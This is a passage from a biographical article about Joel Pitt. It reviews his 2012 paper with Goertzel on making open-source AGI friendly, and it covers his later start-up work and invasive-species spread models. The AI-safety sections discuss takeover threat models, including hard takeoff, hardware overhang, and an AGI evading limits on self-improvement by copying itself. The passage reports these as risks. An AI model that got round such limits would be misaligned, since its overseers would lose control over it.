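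The paper touches only briefly on a drawback of the network. If the related concepts give a goal its meaning, then that meaning changes whenever the concepts do, and a learning system changes its concepts all the time. An AGI could keep "benefit people" as its top goal for years while its idea of a benefit drifted. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that even mild drift might be catastrophic, so they wanted an AGI to prove, before it modified itself, that the change would leave its goals intact. They conceded that such proofs might be impossible. Goertzel and Pitt had already given up on guarantees of this kind. They proposed instead an AGI that wants to consult people and other AGIs about each change, which would make it less likely to veer off unnoticed.

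OpenCog itself had made little progress in this direction. Its characters had demands for energy, certainty (which encouraged them to explore) and the company of others. Goertzel and Pitt said that these demands were not chosen to promote friendliness, and they were still studying how the demands interacted.

### Extrapolated and blended values

Someone still has to choose the top goals. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roughly, software would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and an AGI should act on the wishes they would then share.

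In 2010 Goertzel had proposed an alternative to CEV called coherent aggregated volition, which looks for a compact and consistent set of values close to the ones people actually hold. The paper illustrates the difference with Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Both approaches leave out the killing, CEV because Bob's better self would reject it, and coherent aggregated volition because few people share the wish and it fits badly with humanity's other values.

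Readers took "aggregated" to mean an average, so Goertzel and Pitt renamed the idea coherent blended volition. A blend keeps the essential parts of each view and combines them into something new. They modeled the blending on a method that Adam Kahane and Peter Senge describe, which contributed to the peaceful end of apartheid in South Africa. People on opposing sides worked through possible futures together in great detail. This built trust, shifted discussion from abstract principles to concrete situations, and sometimes produced ideas that neither side would have reached alone.

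Goertzel and Pitt's main disagreement with CEV was over who should do the extrapolating. They preferred people, helped by the internet, to software. They argued that CEV could be programmed in many ways, and that choosing one would itself take subtle human judgement. They saw no strong basis for assuming that everyone's wishes would converge, or that the result would make sense to people if they did. They also thought that good tools for discussion would be easier to build than software capable of CEV. However, they didn't think the internet of 2012 was adequate, because of its short messages, like-minded groups and search engines that show people what they already believe.

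Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed that CEV might require a computer to model everyone on Earth and how their values would develop, and that a process people carry out themselves avoids most of that computation. But they raised two objections. If an AGI gains control before the discussion has finished, it never receives the agreed values. And in large groups, requiring complete consensus lets anyone who would lose from a change block it.

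Goertzel and Pitt could answer the second objection in part, since a blend doesn't have to give anyone everything they want. But they required everyone to agree that the blend keeps enough of their own view, so anyone could still veto it. For everyday decisions, they suggested that an AGI might act on a profile of each person's beliefs and call for fuller discussion when an issue is contentious. They also imagined an AGI moderating the debate. This is circular, because people would have to trust the moderator's values before they had settled what an AGI's values should be.

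In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation* (2015), the philosopher John Gray Cox borrowed the aim of "biasing the odds" and did not criticise the nine proposals. Cox argued that standard ethical theories are a poor guide for an AGI because they let a single judge deduce the right answer from a principle. Instead, Cox thought an AGI should learn to negotiate and should follow the "Rainbow Rule" of treating others as they would want it to treat them. This resembles blended volition, except that the AGI itself takes part in the negotiation. Cox also argued that a truly ethical AGI might act against human interests because people so often behave unethically, a problem that Goertzel and Pitt did not address. Cox's solution was that humans would have to become more ethical too.

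### Why sooner

Goertzel and Pitt's ninth proposal is to start serious AGI work early. This sounds incautious, and they called it somewhat ironic themselves. They argued that hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same AGI design takes longer to build today than it will in ten years. If serious work starts while the tools are poor, progress will be slow enough for ethical theory to keep up. If it starts late, people who care little about ethics could use powerful tools to rush ahead.

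As a hypothetical example, if a project would take 20 years with the tools of 2012 but five with those of 2032, starting in 2012 would produce AGI in 2032, and starting in 2032 would produce it in 2037. The later start would give ethicists five more years in total, but only five years with working systems instead of 20. The case for starting sooner therefore assumes that ethical theory depends on experience with real, partly built AGI. Goertzel and Pitt believed this, and wanted to revise their ideas at each stage in light of new data. Someone who thinks the hard problems are philosophical and can be worked on at any time has much less reason to hurry.

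It also matters whether early work speeds up later work. Code, trained developers and proof that an approach works all carry over, so the careless project of 2032 might need only three years because of what the careful one had published. Helping later projects is close to being the purpose of open-source software. Goertzel and Pitt didn't address this objection, and their own prediction that exciting results would bring more money into AGI supports it. They hoped that more money would then go to AGI ethics as well. Whether "sooner" helps depends on whether funding for AGI or for AGI ethics grows faster, and they gave no estimate.

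A user of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, recommended the paper in the post *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* but doubted that its approach would work in a hard takeoff or with a serious hardware overhang. In a hard takeoff, an AGI's power grows too fast for people to correct mistakes. In a hardware overhang, cheap computing power is already plentiful when the software for AGI arrives, so somebody can run thousands of copies at once. The ninth proposal is a reasonable reply to the worry about an overhang, because AGI that arrives while computers are still weak has less spare hardware to take over. This works only if the early effort gets all the way to AGI. If it produces half of the necessary software and then stalls, the overhang keeps growing and less work remains to reach AGI.

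The paper offers slow self-improvement and the community of AGIs as safeguards against a hard takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted both. An AGI might treat a limit on self-improvement as one more obstacle, or get round it by making a copy of itself without the limit. A community could stop a single rogue member, but would be no help if most of its members shared the same flaw. Goertzel and Pitt had already conceded that one AGI might outpace the others, but hoped it would struggle to seize enough of the community's resources, just as a single participant can rarely take over a large network such as Bitcoin.

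A commenter in the LessWrong thread called the argument for "sooner" a little shaky and noted that Goertzel stood to gain if people followed it. He did stand to gain, and he and Pitt were open about this, giving the argument as their reason for working on OpenCog. This interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the gaps in the argument don't depend on who made it.

### Open or closed development

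Goertzel and Pitt preferred open AGI development but called this an intuition, with qualitative arguments on both sides. They distrusted self-appointed elites, even saintly ones. They expected outsiders to find flaws that a closed team would miss, and cited the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They also thought secrecy wouldn't reliably keep AGI from bad people, since a member might defect or somebody might take the project by force. The Singularity Institute had by then come to prefer closed development.

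They conceded that terrorists or other hostile groups could copy an open project and build something terrible with it. But they observed that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorists make little use of it, apparently because the people who join such groups can seldom turn it into working technology. This may not hold for AGI, because a finished AGI could itself supply much of the skill that someone following instructions for a weapon would still need.

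Their discussion of an "AGI Nanny" raises a more awkward case. The Nanny would be a system of at least human-level intelligence that watched over the world and blocked more advanced AGI until people understood it well enough. They imagined one team building the Nanny while another, with no terrorist aims, used its own copy of the same open code to race to launch a rapidly self-improving AGI.

Later descriptions of the paper made its position sound firmer than it was. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited it as an argument for open-source development instead of regulation, and Goertzel recommended it on a web page about transparent AI as an "in-depth discussion" of the value of open source. The paper covers the question in one short section, which opens with a disclaimer that it won't argue the case rigorously.

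### Would governments step in?

Goertzel and Pitt were more confident about governments, which they thought very unlikely to ban AGI. They considered the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is within reach. Before it, they argued, a ban would have to cover useful, profitable software, because nobody can say exactly where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusions. After an AGI Sputnik, they expected countries to see too much advantage in continuing, and the technology to advance faster than countries could negotiate treaties. Cheating would also be easy, since AGI research involves nothing like a nuclear test that other countries could detect. They thought a failed ban might be worse than none if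 it moved the work to "rogue nations".

The writer of the LessWrong post found this convincing. Commenters suggested government restrictions on cryptography and copying as counterexamples, though another pointed out that neither had worked very well. Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted most of the difficulties but still supported regulation, because they regarded an arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes and knew of many technologies that countries had regulated together. They added that cutting-edge research usually needs large investments, which other countries might notice.

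Most of Goertzel and Pitt's argument concerns outright bans, which leaves room for milder rules. Cox drafted a US law that would require researchers applying for federal AI grants to describe how their work might affect the chances of friendly AI, and to report afterwards on whether they had been right. Agencies would have to spend at least 1% of their AI research funds on ethical and social questions. Such a law would apply to both AI and AGI, so it wouldn't need a precise border between them.

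Eleven years after the paper, some of the calls for restraint came from AI developers themselves. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. Neither the statement nor Altman's testimony called for a ban, so they don't contradict the forecast, but part of the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Goertzel and Pitt assumed that those who profit from AI would resist restrictions, yet Altman proposed licensing even though his own company would probably have needed a licence. Their other point, about definitions, holds up better, because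 someone would still have to decide where the threshold lies.

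## Start-ups, data science and machine learning (from 2011)

Pitt left Hong Kong Polytechnic University between May 2011, when the progress report still listed Pitt as manager of the OpenCog team, and the beginning of 2012. The project was meant to last two years from late 2010, so Pitt probably left well before it ended. Pitt then became chief technical officer of Demand Analytics, a Hong Kong start-up. At the start of 2012 Pitt helped the company set up a small development office in Wellington, according to Dragonfly, whose profile of Pitt is the only detailed source for this job. The profile doesn't explain what Demand Analytics sold or what Pitt built there.

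By November 2012 Pitt was working at Dragonfly, a data science firm, on a contract for "the next few months". A mutual friend had introduced Pitt to someone at the firm some years before. Pitt worked on websites and the server software and databases behind them. After a year in business, Pitt was glad "to be able to just focus on code again", which suggests that the job of chief technical officer had involved much besides programming.

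Pitt, now speaking of OpenCog in the past tense, told Dragonfly that the system combined many established machine-learning methods in one framework and "was therefore quite powerful". That inference is doubtful, because methods combined in one framework do not necessarily make each other more effective. When Harrigan and colleagues ran two of OpenCog's components together in 2014, the combination added little.

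### Volumetric video at 8i

Pitt's best documented later job is at 8i, a start-up that makes three-dimensional video of people. The company announced in Scoop's *Film pioneers again choose Wellington* that it would have its headquarters in Wellington and that viewers would watch its recordings at home on the Oculus Rift, a virtual reality headset. According to GamesBeat's *8i's new 3D virtual reality video tech lets you see people*, a viewer can walk around the recorded person and look from any side, whereas an ordinary film shows only the camera's view.

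Pitt was a machine learning researcher at 8i by April 2016, when the chip maker NVIDIA published a short item and video about the work, *Share Your Science* (2016). 8i filmed a performer with several high-definition cameras and turned the footage into a single moving 3D model, using NVIDIA's graphics chips, which can do the same calculation on thousands of pixels at once. Pitt said the company was looking to use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to improve the colouring and depth estimates in real time. NVIDIA reports no results from this plan.

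NVIDIA doesn't describe 8i's algorithm either, but the usual geometry shows why depth is difficult. Two cameras side by side see the same point at slightly different places in their images, and the shift is larger when the point is closer. If the cameras point the same way, the distance to the point is

distance = f × B / shift

where B is the gap between the cameras and f is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and B is half a metre. A point on a face two metres away then shifts by 250 pixels, and a mistake of one pixel moves it by about 8 millimetres, enough to spoil a nose. At four metres the same mistake costs about 32 millimetres. Mistakes are likely on bare skin or plain cloth, where many patches look alike and the software can match the wrong ones. A neural network that has trained on many examples can learn which shapes are plausible and correct some of these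 errors, which is presumably what attracted 8i to the idea.

Pitt was probably still at 8i in 2017, because a paper published that September lists Pitt's affiliation as "8i, Wellington". When Pitt left is unclear. 8i's undated team page names four people, none of them Pitt, but the company has offices in several countries and may well employ others.

An undated and apparently machine-written profile, me.sh's *Joel Pitt*, calls Pitt a "Principal Machine Learning Research Engineer" at 8i. It is also the only source for jobs at Ideegeo Group, SingularityNET (as an AI developer) and Trove (as a data scientist), for the founding of NetEmpathy, and for a directorship of the OpenCog Foundation. Better sources confirm several of the posts it lists, including those at Demand Analytics, Dragonfly and 8i, so the others are plausible. But the profile gives no dates, and much of the rest is praise that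 could apply to anyone in the field.

### How far ahead a spread model can see

Pitt kept up the ecological work during these jobs. While Pitt was still in Hong Kong, the journal *Ecological Modelling* published a study of *Buddleja davidii*, or butterfly bush, a garden shrub from China. It is a serious weed in New Zealand, especially in the central North Island. It competes with seedling trees in plantations, pushes out native plants and invades gravel riverbeds, where it causes silt to build up after floods, according to Landcare Research's *Buddleia be gone*.

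The Argentine ant study had tested Pitt's model on one invasion from one starting point. In *Temporal limits to simulating the future spread pattern of invasive species* (2011), Pitt, Kriticos and Dodd fitted a spread model to European records of Buddleja and then ran it in New Zealand from several historical distributions. This was a more demanding test because the New Zealand records were not used to fit the model. Using several starting dates also let the researchers see how forecast quality changed over longer periods.

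They also changed how they scored the forecasts. The ant study had mostly counted the share of known sites that fell inside the predicted area (the sensitivity). A forecast can score perfectly on this by marking the whole country. The usual remedy is to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of empty places that the model wrongly marks as occupied. Pitt and colleagues replaced the second quantity with the proportion of the available area that the simulated plant took up. They don't explain why in their abstract, but the reason is probably that a blank spot on a map of weed records may just be a place where nobody looked. They then measured part of the area under each curve and tracked it over time.

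The forecasts included every known site, but beyond about a decade their specificity became very low, meaning they marked far too much land. Pitt and colleagues attribute this to the way the process multiplies. Every new site can produce further jumps, and each step of the simulation starts from where the last one ended, so small differences between runs grow. After enough steps, the runs have so little in common that their average covers almost everywhere the plant could reach.

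This result can hold even though the ant study's early forecasts were poor and its later ones better. In the long run a simulated invasion fills the suitable land, so its map looks increasingly like a habitat map. It then contains most of the real sites and does better than a circle that ignores habitat, but it no longer helps a manager much in predicting where the species will be in a particular year. A plain habitat map would do nearly as well and be far cheaper to make.

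The result also weakens an argument Pitt made to Dragonfly the following year, that treatment may be worth the money if a species spreads slowly. Knowing that a species will take thirty years to cross a country requires a thirty-year forecast, so the slowest invasions need the longest forecasts. The ten-year limit comes from one fast-growing shrub, however, and may be longer for a species that produces fewer new colonies a year. Pitt and colleagues concluded that such models had limited use for long-term national strategy but could still help with surveillance, containment and local eradication.

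### Use by other researchers

Pitt had meant the model to work for many species, and mentioned ants, Buddleja, and the invasive plants Scotch broom and old man's beard. Dragonfly reported in 2012 that AgResearch, a New Zealand agricultural research institute, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, were using it to compare the long-term effects and efficiency of weed-control strategies. The link to CSIRO was probably Kriticos. *A Suite of Models to Support the Quantitative Assessment of Spread* (Robinet, Kehlenbeck and colleagues, 2012) lists him at the agency.

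"Long-term" doesn't fit well with the ten-year limit, but comparing strategies is easier than forecasting. If the model exaggerates the spread by half under both of two spraying plans, it can still rank them correctly. It will rank them wrongly if the error affects one plan more, for instance because that plan depends on finding distant colonies early and the model puts them in the wrong places. Dragonfly gives no results from either institute, so it isn't possible to tell how well this worked.

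Pitt also seems to have maintained the software, MDiG, until at least 2012. A copy of the code on GitHub includes instructions, evidently written by Pitt ("I have used it to model the spread of Argentine ant"), that mention a version of the Ubuntu operating system released that April. Because the packaged version of the underlying mapping software had a bug, Ubuntu users first had to build that software from source code, which would have put off many ecologists. According to the instructions, the automatic tests had improved greatly over the past year but were still basic. They also include a proposal to check each module's output against a map of the correct answer.

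### Simulated landscapes

The last of the ecological papers came out in 2017, with Pitt third of six authors. Most studies of how landscape affects an invasion look at one real place, so they can't separate the effect of a feature such as scattered habitat from the effects of the place's other features. Lustig and colleagues combined MDiG with a program that generates artificial landscapes to specification and with standard measures of how much habitat a landscape has, how many patches it is in and how well they connect. MDiG had also gained a module for species whose survival, breeding and movement depend on age.

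They began with a region of 35 by 40 kilometres around the port of Nelson, where the great white butterfly (*Pieris brassicae*) had probably entered New Zealand. They divided it into about 560,000 cells, each 50 metres wide, and made two survival maps, one using temperature and land cover and the other adding elevation. They ran the model 500 times on each map.

With either map, the butterfly occupied little land for seven years and then spread rapidly. Adding elevation cut the proportion of highly suitable land to a third and reduced the area invaded. The butterfly still ended up in about 75% of the suitable land in both cases, because the suitable patches remained well connected. Lustig and colleagues point out that an agency might decide not to attempt eradication if a forecast overstates the spread.

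The researchers' reason for including elevation was weak given how much it affected the results. Conservation staff had seen migrating butterflies follow ridges, which is evidence about where the butterflies fly, but the researchers added elevation to the map of where the butterflies survive. They also compared the two maps only with each other, not with sightings of the butterfly, so the experiment shows that the choice of map matters but not which map is better.

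For the Asian gypsy moth they used artificial landscapes with cells 10 kilometres wide, each either suitable or not. Suitable land made up 35, 55 or 75% of the total, with three degrees of clumping, which makes nine kinds of landscape. Five moths arrived at one spot and the simulation ran for 100 years, again with 500 runs for each combination of growth rate and dispersal ability. Local populations followed a growth rule with an Allee effect, which means that small populations grow poorly or die out, for example because the moths can't find mates. A common way to write this adds a bracket to the logistic growth term in Pitt's thesis:

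growth = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

K, the largest population a cell can hold, is 100 here. When the population N is below the threshold A, the last bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

The moth stayed scarce for about 25 years before increasing rapidly. The thesis had shown a similar delay on uniform land, but only because there were few colonies to spread from. Here, each new colony also had to grow before it could send out moths, which added to the delay. More habitat or better-connected habitat made the moth spread faster but left fewer moths in each place.

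Species with a higher growth rate did better in every landscape, and Lustig and colleagues concluded that growth affects the speed of an invasion more than the ability to travel does. They recommend that agencies give priority to fast-breeding species and aim control at the breeding stages. In the ant study, however, a higher rate of long jumps sped up the invasion markedly. One reason for the difference may be the Allee effect, which makes a long jump useless unless the colony grows afterwards. Another is that the moth experiment included only two levels of dispersal, 3 and 5, and a factor that hardly varies can't have much effect. It is also unclear what those numbers measure. The paper describes them as the average frequency of jumps but gives them in cells, a unit of distance, and for the butterfly it gives a frequency of 11,894 metres.

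Lustig and colleagues say their simulated invasions still need testing against real ones, but the paper is good evidence that MDiG was used beyond Pitt's own projects. Lustig led the study, and the butterfly's dispersal settings came from earlier work by another co-author, Senait Senay.

### AI risk after 2012

Pitt seems to have made no public statement about AI risk between the 2012 paper with Goertzel and late 2026. Goertzel returned to the subject in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), writing that the two of them had "extensively explored" open-source AGI and found that its benefits outweighed the risks. This overstates how thoroughly the paper covered the question, which it treated only briefly.

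Goertzel had also changed position, and now thought open source code was "not enough" to make AGI development open in a fundamental sense. He worried that the first AGIs might develop from systems that a company or an army had programmed to pursue its goals without question. His answer was SingularityNET, a platform for running AI without central control. He hypothesised that a democratic and decentralised basis makes advanced ethical systems more likely to emerge. The platform partly addresses a weakness in the 2012 argument, which is that anyone can read open code but only those with enough computing power can run a large system. It doesn't address the case Goertzel and Pitt had found hardest, in which a rival team takes the code and overtakes the project. A network without central control would have even more trouble stopping such a team. Pitt may have worked for SingularityNET, if the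 me.sh profile is right, but that wouldn't show whether Pitt shared Goertzel's hypothesis.
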